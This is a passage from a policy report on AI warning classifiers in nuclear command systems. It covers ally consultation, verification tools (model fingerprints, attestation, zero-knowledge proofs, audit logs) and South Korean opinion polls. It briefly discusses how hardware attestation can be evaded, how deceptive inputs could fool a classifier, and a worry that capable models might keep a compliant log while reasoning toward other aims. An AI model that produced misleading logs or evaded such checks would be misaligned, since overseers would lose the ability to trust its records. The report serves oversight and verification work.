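- After a false alarm, both sides review the recordings before either one publicly blames the other's equipment.
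- If the ally withdraws, the guarantor stops using new tracks at once and leaves the old ones out of the next retraining.

The guarantor may object that a radar with so many conditions is worth less than another satellite. The third condition could indeed delay the sharing of urgent warnings, so the two governments should agree in advance on a list of countries that may receive them. Allies without sensors get nothing from such an agreement and would depend on the other options.

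An official with limited time should start with the data rules and the technical subgroup, because both concern the allies most exposed to the classifier's mistakes. The yearly agenda item takes so little effort that there is no reason to delay it until the other measures are in place.

### The minutes after a warning

The missile in the earlier example needs ten minutes to reach the ally. If sensors detect it after one minute, analysts today need five minutes to identify it and one more to inform the guarantor's leaders, which leaves three minutes before impact. The classifier identifies it in seconds. The officer then needs perhaps two minutes to check the result against a second sensor and one to inform the leaders, which leaves six minutes.

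The question is how long it takes to speak to the ally's leader. These figures are assumptions, which drills should replace.

| Step | Leader in the office | Leader asleep or travelling | Duty officer with agreed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confirm identity | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Find the leader and connect a secure line | 3 min | 10 min | none |
| Explain the warning, through an interpreter if necessary | 2 min | 2 min | none |
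| Decide and reply | 2 min | 2 min | 1 min |
| **Total** | **8 min** | **15 min** | **2 min** |

The classifier has doubled the time available for the call from three minutes to six, but the call takes eight even in office hours. The guarantor could gain two more minutes by dropping the officer's check. The call would then just fit if the leader was at a desk, but the ally would have given up its main safeguard against a false warning in order to be consulted.

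Starting the call earlier works better. If the ally receives the classifier's unchecked alert at minute one, its staff can look for the leader while the officer is still checking the alert. In office hours the conversation would end at minute nine, but at night it would still fail. Calling earlier would also lead to some needless calls. With 200 ambiguous events a year in the ally's region, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wake the leader unnecessarily about once in five years, and a rate of 1 per cent about twice a year.

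Nobody can rely on reaching a leader in time, so the two governments have to divide the decisions beforehand. Sending people to shelters and firing interceptors cannot wait, and an allied duty officer can do both under standing orders. A nuclear response to an attack on the ally can usually wait for hours, because submarines at sea would survive the attack. A guarantor therefore cannot cite the ten-minute limit as a reason not to consult allies on the decision they care about most. Consultation is harder when the guarantor's own territory is attacked, because intercontinental missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive and its leader may feel pressure to act before they land.

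In 1962 NATO's nuclear members undertook to consult allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances permitted, which left that judgement to the guarantor. A guarantor that relies on fast software could claim that there is never time. A hypothetical agreed card for the classifier would make that claim harder to defend.

| Event | The ally's duty officer | The guarantor |
|---|---|---|
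| Classifier raises an unchecked alert | Wakes the leader and readies interceptors, but sounds no sirens | Sends the alert within ten seconds, marked "unchecked", and leaves nuclear forces as they are |
| Officer confirms it | Sounds sirens and fires interceptors | Takes only the steps on an agreed list until the leaders have spoken |
| Officer rejects it | Stands down | Sends an explanation within 24 hours |
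| Second sensor is unavailable | Treats the alert as real for shelter and interceptors | Reports the warning as unconfirmed |
| Line fails | Acts on the ally's own radar | Keeps trying, and follows the ally's written instructions |
| Software predicts a launch in the coming days | Calls the defence minister | Consults before any strike on the missiles |
| Leaders consider a nuclear response | Keeps the line open | Hears the ally's leader first, as long as its forces are safe |

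An adversary could delay the guarantor's response by killing the ally's leaders or cutting the line, and an ally that fears abandonment would strongly object to a rule that rewarded this. The ally can therefore write instructions in advance for what it wants if nobody can be reached. The agreed list of steps could leak and help an adversary plan, so only a few people on each side should have it, and it should change from time to time.

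When software predicts a launch days ahead, there is time to consult allies, so failing to do so would be a choice. Allies should press hardest for consultation in this case.

Drills will show whether the card works, and some of the calls should come at three in the morning. If 50 calls in a row get through in time, the failure rate is probably below 6 per cent, by the same 3/n rule that applies to the classifier. Weekly test calls would reach 50 in about a year, compared with 25 years for two exercises a year.

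### How consultation fails

A guarantor can brief allies fully and still ignore them. For example, an ally may hear about version 5 of a classifier only when the decision to release it is final, too late for its questions to affect the outcome. Sohn's request to take part at the front end is a response to this pattern. An ally can check whether its input has any effect by recording each comment it makes, the date of the guarantor's decision and whether anything changed. If two years of comments have changed nothing, the meetings are a courtesy, and the ally might ask for one thing it could decide itself, such as the alert format its own officers will see.

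Unequal access may also leave the allies in most danger knowing the least. An ally with a useful radar can bargain for a seat in the subgroup and a desk in the warning centre, but an ally close to the adversary with no radar cannot. The guarantor can reduce the gap by giving every ally the results for its own region, whether or not that ally supplies data. It should also tell allies outside the subgroup that the subgroup exists, because if they learn this from a newspaper, they will assume the subgroup discusses much more than it does.

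Either side can leak the other's data. In 2023 a member of the US Air National Guard posted classified documents online, some of which described private discussions among South Korean officials. An ally that shares radar tracks is trusting the guarantor's security as well as its good intentions. Security guidelines such as those of June 2026 should therefore bind both sides and require each to report a leak of the other's data promptly. Otherwise the ally may learn that a radar is compromised only after an adversary has used the leaked data.

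Consultation is most likely to break down in a crisis, as it did during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. The United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world, including nuclear forces, and told most NATO allies only afterwards. The Nuclear Planning Group was almost seven years old, and its members had discussed nuclear policy at length. But a few people in Washington decided on the alert overnight, and nothing in the procedure required them to consult allies first.

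Software could make it easier for a guarantor to skip consulting an ally, because a fast warning gives officials a better excuse for haste. It could also make consultation harder to skip if the classifier sends its alerts to the ally automatically. Nobody in the guarantor's capital would have to remember to call, and anyone who wanted to withhold the alerts would have to switch off the feed. The ally would then notice that its weekly test message had stopped, and its duty officer should have orders to ask why within the hour.

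## Verifying claims without revealing the system

An ally can notice when a weekly test message stops, but it has no similar way to tell whether the guarantor is using the classifier it described, whether the error rate is worse than reported, or whether anyone checks the alerts overnight. It needs a way to verify such claims without relying on the guarantor's word. The guarantor could hand over the classifier for inspection, but that would expose the secrets it has most reason to keep. Nuclear weapons inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s.

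### What warhead inspectors learned

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that arms treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without learning how a warhead works. But the Soviet SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked from the outside like the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Checking a warhead itself is harder, because the radiation that identifies it also reveals what it is made of.

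An information barrier is a device or procedure that lets an inspector see the answer to an agreed question but not the secret data behind it. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), their working paper for a treaty conference that year, calls the project the first attempt by a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state to collaborate in this field. A detector recorded gamma rays from a sealed container, and software compared them with the declared material. The device then showed a green or a red light and erased the measurements. Because such a light could be rigged, the two countries designed the device jointly and each built a prototype. They used ordinary commercial parts so that inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then take the original away to examine it.

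In June 2009, Britain and Norway tested an inspection device at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, the British played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The device showed a green light all four times the inspectors used it, and they reported high confidence that nobody had diverted the material.

A good deal still went wrong. Some of the tamper-evident seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors could hardly seal the vehicles at all. At times they outnumbered their escorts, so some of them had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. The host supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and nobody checked that it was genuine. The most serious problem, which the team called the initialization problem, was that no measurement could show that the object in the first container had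 been a bomb of the declared type. If it had not been, an unbroken record of where the container went would not show much.

A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, used real security rules, and the host was under orders to put secrecy first. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015), the Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and could not learn how the container was made. The host described the building so vaguely that the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. The inspectors left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantlement, and wondered whether the host could fake a measurement. The device improved, and by 2012 the team was testing it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland to check whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold. In 2015 the two governments still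 called the device a research tool.

Much of this applies to a warning classifier. A signed "yes" from the guarantor's computer is no better evidence than a green light from a device that only the guarantor designed. The initialization problem also applies, since a model that passes in a laboratory may not be the one running in the warning centre. But plutonium gives off radiation whether or not its owner cooperates, and software has no such signal. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI lacks any comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. An ally therefore has to rely on the tools below, most of which need the guarantor's help.

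### A fingerprint of the model

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, usually 256 bits long, that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight in a model's file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to construct a second file that matches it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe this in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* as locking a large piece of data so that its owner can no longer change it.

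When the test office approves version 5 of the classifier, it could compute that version's fingerprint and give it to the ally. If version 5 raised a false alarm a year later, the guarantor could not present a better model to investigators as version 5. Computing the fingerprint takes seconds and requires no new equipment, and any guarantor could do it now.

If the fingerprint covers only the weights, engineers could change the code that prepares the radar tracks and the fingerprint would still match. The alarm threshold needs its own fingerprint, because the centre may change it during a crisis. If the threshold is a number between 0 and 1 with three decimal places, an adversary could compute the fingerprints of all thousand possibilities and see which one matched. The usual defence is to attach a long random number to the threshold before computing the fingerprint and to reveal that number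 only to the people who will check. Publishing the fingerprints would also reveal when each update was made, so the guarantor should give them only to the allies' cleared staff.

Engineers often compress a model to fit particular hardware, which changes its fingerprint even though the model behaves much the same. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) do the compression inside protected hardware, which signs a statement linking the old and new fingerprints. A bigger problem is that a fingerprint identifies a file but does not show that anyone is running it, and protected hardware helps with this too.

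### Attestation

Attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a computer chip that identifies the software running on it. Some processors contain an isolated region, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. As software loads into this region, the chip records its fingerprint. To check the classifier, the ally sends a random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and the fingerprint, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The ally checks that the signature is genuine, the fingerprint matches version 5, and the number is the one it just sent, which rules out an old report.

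Intel and AMD already sell processors with trusted execution environments, and Nvidia's H100 chips, which many AI systems run on, support the feature. The weakness is that the ally has to trust both the manufacturer and the guarantor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of the evidence depends on the manufacturer, how well the protected region is built, and whether the list of approved versions is up to date. Cloud companies sell the feature to customers who do not want to trust the company's staff, but a guarantor owns the building and the machine, and can work on the chip for as long as it likes. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a trusted execution environment is not secure by design against a physical attacker, so its surroundings have to be assessed separately. Schnabl and colleagues are more optimistic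 because such chips also encrypt their memory, but they cite several successful attacks.

If the guarantor is the United States, the chip manufacturer will probably be American too. An ally that suspects Washington of deliberate fraud would gain little from a signature that Washington might be able to obtain by pressure. But attestation works well for an ally that worries only that someone loaded the wrong version by mistake. The two governments could also run the same check on chips from several manufacturers and let the ally choose which signature to believe, though as Schnabl and colleagues point out, a flaw in any one of those chips could then leak the model.

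*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the extra encryption may slow some AI systems unacceptably. The tool has to answer within two to five seconds, so engineers would have to measure the delay before the guarantor agreed. A report covers only the machine that produced it. If the officer's screen takes its alerts from a second computer, a perfect report from the first would not cover those alerts, and only a person tracing the cables would discover the second computer.

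In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that features built into chips could eventually verify rules on large AI projects with a smaller margin of error than any other method. They also expect that a determined state will be able to get round these features until researchers make substantial progress. As of 2026, attestation can catch mistakes but not a government that is trying to cheat.

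### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the classifier, the statement might be "the model with this fingerprint, given this track, produced a score of 0.93". The ally could confirm it without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

In such proofs, as Xia and colleagues explain, engineers rewrite the model's calculation as a large set of equations in whole numbers. The guarantor's computer works out every intermediate value and fixes those values with cryptographic fingerprints so they can't be changed later. The checker then sends random challenges, which a cheating guarantor would almost certainly fail. Much of a neural network consists of very long sums, and a technique called sumcheck halves the number of terms in each round of challenges, so a sum with a billion terms takes only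 about 30 rounds. Functions that are hard to write as equations go into a table fixed beforehand, and the proof shows that every value used appears in the table.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow. One pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) takes nearly 15 minutes to prove. One system needed 21.8 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Proving times are falling quickly, however. *DiFR* (November 2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list one that proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute on small models, and a company's claim, not peer reviewed, of 53 tokens a second on a 31-billion-parameter model.

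A warning classifier is probably much smaller than these language models, though nobody has published a proving time for one. Even 20 seconds would be too slow for the alert itself, but the guarantor could send the warning at once and prove the score later, when the two governments review what happened.

These proofs cover only arithmetic. A proof would show that the classifier scored a track at 0.93, not that 0.93 was the right score or that the track came from a real radar. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured also round a model's numbers before generating a proof, so the guarantor would have to deploy the rounded copy or show that it agrees with the original.

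*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter method that commits to a calculation in under six milliseconds, whereas a full zero-knowledge proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model takes 388 seconds to produce. The method would be a poor fit for a guarantor because each proof contains some of the model's weights.

Two friendly governments can use a simpler method than zero-knowledge proofs. After a false alarm, engineers from both sides meet in the guarantor's laboratory, load the model whose fingerprint the ally already holds, feed it the recorded track and check whether it produces the same score. Their equipment has to be set up so that the same input always gives the same output, which engineers know how to do. The check takes an afternoon and costs a few air fares. Zero-knowledge proofs become worthwhile when the guarantor has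 to convince many allies that it cannot invite to the laboratory.

### Tests on cases the ally supplies

The tools so far identify the model and what it computed, but they do not show how well it performs. The ally can measure that by testing the classifier on recordings from its own radar. But both the recordings and the classifier are secret, and if the guarantor's engineers saw the recordings beforehand, they could train the model to pass.

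Schnabl and colleagues designed a procedure for AI companies and their auditors that allies could also use. The ally would encrypt its test cases and scoring program, and the guarantor would encrypt the classifier. A trusted execution environment would decrypt both, run the test and release a single result, with a signed statement tying that result to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the cases. This would serve as an information barrier for software, since neither government would see the other's secrets.

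The team's prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter language model on a commercial cloud service. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside the protected region, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and 12 cents on a graphics chip. The prototype handled fewer than two tokens a second, against 202 on the graphics chip. The researchers expect protected graphics chips to bring the overhead down to about five times. Even the prototype's speed might be tolerable for a classifier that can run overnight. The method has had no military trial and, like any attestation, depends on trust in the hardware.

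The two governments also have to limit how much information the tests reveal. A pass or fail result reveals at most one bit, and a count of errors in 3,000 cases reveals at most 12. But if the ally could submit single tracks as often as it liked, a spy in its ministry could find the classifier's blind spots almost as well as if he had stolen its weights. An agreement might therefore allow two tests a year, each with at least 1,000 cases. Both sides should read the scoring program line by line, because a program written by one side alone could leak secrets hidden in the result.

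Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technical solutions that are not yet feasible. If the hardware is not ready, the ally's engineers could carry their recordings to the guarantor's laboratory, watch the test and take the recordings home. The ally would have to trust the guarantor not to copy them, but this method is available today.

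Whichever form the test takes, it needs a fingerprint of the model being tested. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that behavioural tests cover only known patterns and cannot show that the model in service is the one that was tested.

### What 3,000 clean results prove

Suppose the ally supplies 3,000 recordings of harmless events, such as space launches, falling debris and aircraft, and the classifier labels none of them an attack. If the cases are independent, the 3/n rule puts the true false-alarm rate, e, below about 0.1 per cent. The equation behind the rule gives the exact figure, which is the highest e at which a clean result would still happen one time in 20:

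(1 − e)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The ally can be 95 per cent confident in this bound, meaning that a classifier with a rate of 0.1 per cent or worse would fail this test at least 95 times in 100.

A good classifier can fail it too. If the true rate is 0.05 per cent, twice as good as required, the chance of a clean result is only 22 per cent. The governments can make the test fairer by adding cases and allowing an error or two:

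| Harmless cases | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% | If it is 0.05% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 92% | 31% | 5% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 97% | 39% | 5% |

They should choose a row before the test and stick to it. If a classifier with a rate of exactly 0.1 per cent gets three attempts at the first test, each on fresh cases, its chance of passing at least once rises from 5 to 14 per cent. The ally should therefore hear about every attempt, including the failures.

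Finding enough independent cases is harder than the arithmetic. The ally's radar detects about 200 ambiguous events a year, so 3,000 events require 15 years of recordings. Cutting each event into ten tracks would yield 3,000 tracks in 18 months, but tracks of the same space launch resemble each other, and a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get others wrong too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tracks per event and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tracks are equivalent to about 545 independent cases, and the bound rises to 0.55 per cent.

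The result also applies only to events like those in the test, and an adversary trying to deceive the classifier would not pick tracks at random. Suppose one possible track in a million would fool it. A test on 3,000 random tracks would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a track, but an adversary who had found one could use it to fool the classifier every time. The ally could ask its own specialists to design deceptive tracks and submit them within the agreed limit. Any that worked would be useful to know about, but finding none would not show that none existed.

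Another gap is that the 3,000 harmless recordings test for false alarms but not for missed attacks. To test for those, the ally would need recordings of attacks, and nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack. More recordings of the kind already available would not fix this, because the formula assumes that the test cases and the real event come from the same population.

The War on the Rocks article *When the world's at stake* proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, which would give tests a target. But a test of the classifier covers only one of the many steps that could lead to such a launch, and the steps that depend on people need other methods.

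### Watching people and reading logs

*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states have still not made clear what they mean by human control. An inspector can check for human control only after the two governments have defined it as something the inspector can see.

According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), human authority is real when staff can reject the software's output without breaking the workflow, can see which model and data produced it, and must pass doubtful cases to more senior people, and when the output cannot trigger action by itself. An inspector could check most of this in a day. She would ask one officer to reject an alert during a drill and see what happened next, ask another to show which version of the software had raised it, and have an engineer disconnect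 an officer's console to confirm that no alert went any further.

Checking that officers think before they approve is harder. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in a recent war approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, without examining how the system had classified the target. A log would have recorded each of those approvals as a human decision. Logs can still help if they also record the time between alert and decision, whether the officer opened the second sensor's display, and how many alerts officers rejected. If officers never reject the false alarms included in the drills, their review is a formality.

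The guarantor can make a log hard to rewrite by putting the fingerprint of each entry into the next one and sending the latest fingerprint to the ally every day. Changing an old entry would alter every fingerprint after it. This protects existing entries, but an officer can still log a check he never did. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* raises a related worry that more capable models might leave a perfectly compliant record while reasoning towards something else. A language model that drafts assessments could do this more easily than a classifier that only sorts tracks, so its log would reassure an ally less.

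If officers skip the second-sensor check on 5 per cent of shifts, an inspector who visits on 12 random days a year has a 46 per cent chance of catching a skipped check. She would need 59 visits for a 95 per cent chance. Officers also behave better when watched, so the real chance is lower. A liaison officer who works in the centre every day would see far more, because people cannot stay on their best behaviour for months.

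Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop were more worried about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about those people can validate without time pressure. Inspectors will nearly always see the second kind. Even if a guarantor has followed its procedure for ten years, no inspection can rule out that it will abandon the procedure in a nuclear crisis. This is the firmest limit on verifying human control, and better cryptography would not remove it.

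### Which claims an ally can check

| Claim | How the ally could check it | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the version that was tested" | Fingerprint, plus attestation or a supervised look at the machine in service | Deliberate tampering with the hardware |
| "It raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events" | Test on the ally's own recordings | Deceptive inputs and events unlike the recordings |
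| "It cannot send an order to any force" | Engineers trace the connections and read the interface code | Connections added later, or through another system |
| "An officer checks every alert" | Drills, logs, random visits, a liaison officer | Haste, rubber-stamping and behaviour in a real crisis |
| "There is no AI anywhere in the chain" | No reliable method | Nearly everything |

The first claim can be verified with existing tools, and it makes sense to start there because the results of the later checks depend on it. The last claim may be impossible to prove, because a guarantor would have to open every system that informs a nuclear decision, including intelligence tools outside NC3, and show that none contains a learned model. Such a model can be a few megabytes inside an ordinary software update. An analyst can also use a chatbot on another network and paste the result into a briefing.

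Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspections focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite these inspections. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers to investigate suspect sites, and no major failure of the stronger system is known. But a hidden AI model would be harder to find than a hidden enrichment plant because it doesn't need the same buildings, power and rare equipment. An ally told "there is no AI anywhere" should ask for a narrower claim that it can test, such as "no generative model writes the text on this screen".

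### How much proof an ally needs, and who should look

The British and Norwegian teams came to distinguish trust from confidence. Their academic partners at King's College London defined trust as a belief about another party's intentions and confidence as a judgement based on evidence. A state can trust a partner completely and still be unable to detect a change in the partner's behaviour. In their 2015 paper, Norway and the United Kingdom maintain that verifying warhead dismantlement has to produce high confidence however much the parties trust each other.

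Allies can usually accept less proof than adversaries need, because they worry less about deliberate cheating than about the guarantor being mistaken, careless or likely to change its mind under pressure. A test on the ally's recordings directly checks for mistakes, while zero-knowledge proofs and tamper-proof chips mainly guard against fraud, so an ally with a limited budget should pay for the test.

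Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of when checks are worthwhile. Suppose a reliable guarantor would pass a year of spot checks 95 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one 40 per cent of the time, because it could rehearse for the visits. An ally that starts out 70 per cent sure that the guarantor is reliable would be 85 per cent sure after a pass and 16 per cent sure after a failure. A promise alone would make it 71 per cent sure. An ally that starts out 95 per cent sure would rise to only 98 per cent after a pass and fall to 61 per cent after a failure. These figures are invented, but they suggest that verification does most for allies whose trust is weak, and why a guarantor might prefer not to offer it to the allies that trust it most.

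The ally's own engineers are the natural inspectors, and small allies could send a joint team. Britain might check American software for NATO, because its officials already handle American nuclear secrets. The two countries have researched warhead monitoring together for years, and the US Department of Energy (2017) says the key to an effective regime is balancing the need to protect information with the need to provide enough of it. However, Britain also depends on American goodwill. An international agency would be more independent, but more people could then leak secrets. Any inspectors will probably grow friendly with their hosts, as the teams in Norway did, and mistake that friendship for evidence that the hosts' claims are true.

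Inspecting software would be easier than inspecting a warhead in one respect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build weapons, so the British could never have shown the Norwegians a real warhead design. A warning classifier contains no weapon design, so the main obstacle to inspecting one is the guarantor's own secrecy rules.

### Why guarantors may refuse, and whether any has tried

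Guarantors have reasons to refuse verification apart from the risk of leaks. A failed test would be very hard to keep quiet, and it would please an adversary and alarm the ally. Engineers dislike putting foreign code or extra hardware near a warning system, and a guarantor might have to recertify it afterwards. Once one ally has inspected, others will ask to, and Russia or China may demand the same. The hosts in Norway also learned that individually harmless requests can become sensitive when inspectors combine the answers. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them.

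*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) observes that states are often reluctant to enter security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities, though it adds that governments lack full information about their allies as well as their adversaries. The political climate has also worsened, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

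No state is publicly known to have let an ally verify AI in its nuclear command system, though such an arrangement might be secret, particularly between close partners such as the United States and Canada. The nearest public precedents are the exercises in Norway and Britain, which did not involve AI, and the cloud prototype, in which no government took part. The nuclear-armed states are not holding active talks about how to put human control into practice and enforce it, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

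The history of nuclear inspection is a little more encouraging. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, which trusted each other far less than any allies do, eventually disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases and let inspectors in. The strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors examined research reactors before they examined every nuclear facility in a country, and intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

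A guarantor and an ally could begin in the same way, outside NC3. They could choose a classifier they already share for conventional missile defence, record its fingerprint, and run it on a few hundred of the ally's recordings in the guarantor's laboratory with both teams present. If it made no errors on 300 cases, they could conclude only that its error rate was probably below about 1 per cent, which is not precise enough for planning. But the teams would learn whose lawyers object, which questions the hosts cannot answer, and whether the recordings load, before anything nuclear depended on the outcome.

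## Judging whether allies are reassured, and responding when something goes wrong

A joint trial on a conventional classifier would show whether two governments can inspect software together, but not whether the ally is reassured afterwards or ought to be. A guarantor can raise an ally's confidence in a bad system with a good briefing, so officials should judge their work by whether the ally's expectations match the system's record.

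Officials cannot observe allies' confidence directly, so they infer it from what allied governments say in public and ask in private, from surveys of experts and citizens, and from hedging (the steps an ally takes in case the guarantee fails).

### What allies say and ask

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative. A government that doubts its guarantor has good reason to hide its doubts, since an adversary might exploit them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held workshops with American and European experts in the winter of 2024–25. According to its paper *What Allies Want*, allied leaders who were publicly preparing for a smaller American role mostly added that they preferred the existing partnership, which both confident and worried governments can say.

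Timing can also obscure a briefing's effect. CSIS suggests that, until Washington publishes strategy documents, allies may judge American reliability by officials' remarks, such as Vice President Vance's at Munich in February 2025. If the guarantor briefs an ally on the classifier a week before a speech like that, the ally's mood the following month will be weak evidence of how the briefing went. The guarantor could brief two similar allies six months apart and compare the questions they ask in between, since both would have heard the same speeches. Two countries are a tiny sample, but comparing them is still better than watching one ally before and after.

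An ally's private questions are more informative because someone in its ministry had to think of them. The earlier test was whether an ally keeps asking about something a disclosure should have settled. Silence is harder to interpret because the ally may be satisfied, may have decided that asking is useless, or may have lost the only engineer who understood the subject. The guarantor can ask which questions the ally has given up asking.

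Closed meetings are another way to gauge allies' confidence. CSIS and South Korea's Asan Institute brought experts and former officials together between late 2025 and early 2026 to discuss the credibility of the American guarantee. Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, but organisers choose who attends, and people who have left office may not have seen the latest briefings.

### Trusting the guarantee and wanting a bomb

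Guarantors worry most about allies hedging by seeking their own nuclear weapons, and the best data on this comes from South Korea. In a February 2026 poll of 1,000 people for the Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), 59.1 per cent said the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to a North Korean nuclear attack on the South, about ten points more than a year before. In the same poll, a record 80 per cent wanted South Korea to develop its own nuclear weapons.

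If South Koreans wanted a bomb only because they doubted the Americans, support for a national arsenal should fall as confidence in the United States rises. Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, looked for this link among individuals, using a 2023 poll of 1,008 South Koreans by the East Asia Institute in Seoul. Respondents who expected American nuclear retaliation were about 8 percentage points more likely to support a national arsenal, other things being equal. Those who thought the Washington Declaration was an adequate response to North Korea were 16 to 17 points more likely to support one.

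Kim and Jeong's explanation is that South Koreans trust the guarantee today but want a bomb in case it weakens. People who thought the alliance was losing importance as America declined relative to China were 8 or 9 points more likely to want one, and those pessimistic about relations with North Korea were 7 to 9 points more likely. These results are correlations, though, and people who favor military strength in general might both welcome the declaration and want a bomb.

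Kim and Jeong's findings also conflict with Sukin's experiments, which pointed to fear of unwanted nuclear use as a reason for wanting a bomb. Two-thirds of Kim and Jeong's respondents agreed that the alliance could entangle South Korea in regional disputes irrelevant to its interests, but these people were no more likely than others to want a bomb. Kim and Jeong note that Sukin had few older respondents. But they asked about regional disputes, and someone unworried by those could still fear an American nuclear strike on the peninsula.

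Whichever explanation is right, support for a national arsenal is a poor gauge of confidence in the guarantor. The figure also depends heavily on the pollster:

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | What respondents considered | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asan Institute, February | 1,000 | Whether South Korea should develop nuclear weapons | 80% | 14.3% |
| East Asia Institute, July | 1,547 | Whether it should possess them if the North's nuclear threat persists | 69.1% | 19.6% |
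| Gallup Korea, August | 1,001 | Whether it should possess them independently | 65% | 30% |

An official comparing the February and August polls would see a 15-point drop in six months, most of which probably comes from differences in wording and method. Comparisons within one series are safer but can still mislead. Asan's published figure for support rose 3.8 points, from 76.2 per cent in 2025 to 80 per cent in 2026. However, the 2025 answers add up to 100 per cent, while 5.7 per cent of 2026 respondents took neither side. Among those who did take a side, support was 85 per cent, so the true rise may be larger.

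Measured confidence in the guarantor depends just as much on how the question is asked. In 2023, just over half of Asan's respondents expected American nuclear retaliation, compared with only 34.4 per cent in the East Asia Institute poll that Kim and Jeong used. The East Asia Institute also offered a non-nuclear military response as an answer, and 55.8 per cent chose it. Many people who say they expect nuclear retaliation may mean only that the United States would fight.

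The East Asia Institute's yearly polls, reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026), come closest to a before-and-after test of reassurance. Support for a South Korean nuclear arsenal fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent in 2023, after the Washington Declaration, then rose to 71.4 per cent a year later. The declaration may have reassured South Koreans for a year, but North Korea's behaviour also changed from year to year, and there is no comparable country without a declaration to serve as a control.

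Support also falls when pollsters mention possible consequences. In Asan's poll it fell to 63 per cent if sanctions followed, and to 52.2 per cent if American troops might leave. Support does not depend much on fear of an imminent war. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of Gallup's respondents who saw no risk of the North starting a war still wanted nuclear weapons.

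### What experts answer

People who influence policy are more cautious than the public. *Breaking Bad* (Cha, 2026) describes a poll that CSIS sent to more than 1,000 South Korean academics, think-tank experts, business leaders, legislators and officials in early 2024. Only 34 per cent favoured a national nuclear arsenal, compared with 76 per cent in public polls at the time, and 13 per cent were unsure, leaving 53 per cent opposed. Of the opponents, 51 per cent said they would switch if, for example, the United States withdrew its ground troops. If they did, support would reach about 61 per cent, even if none of the undecided changed their minds.

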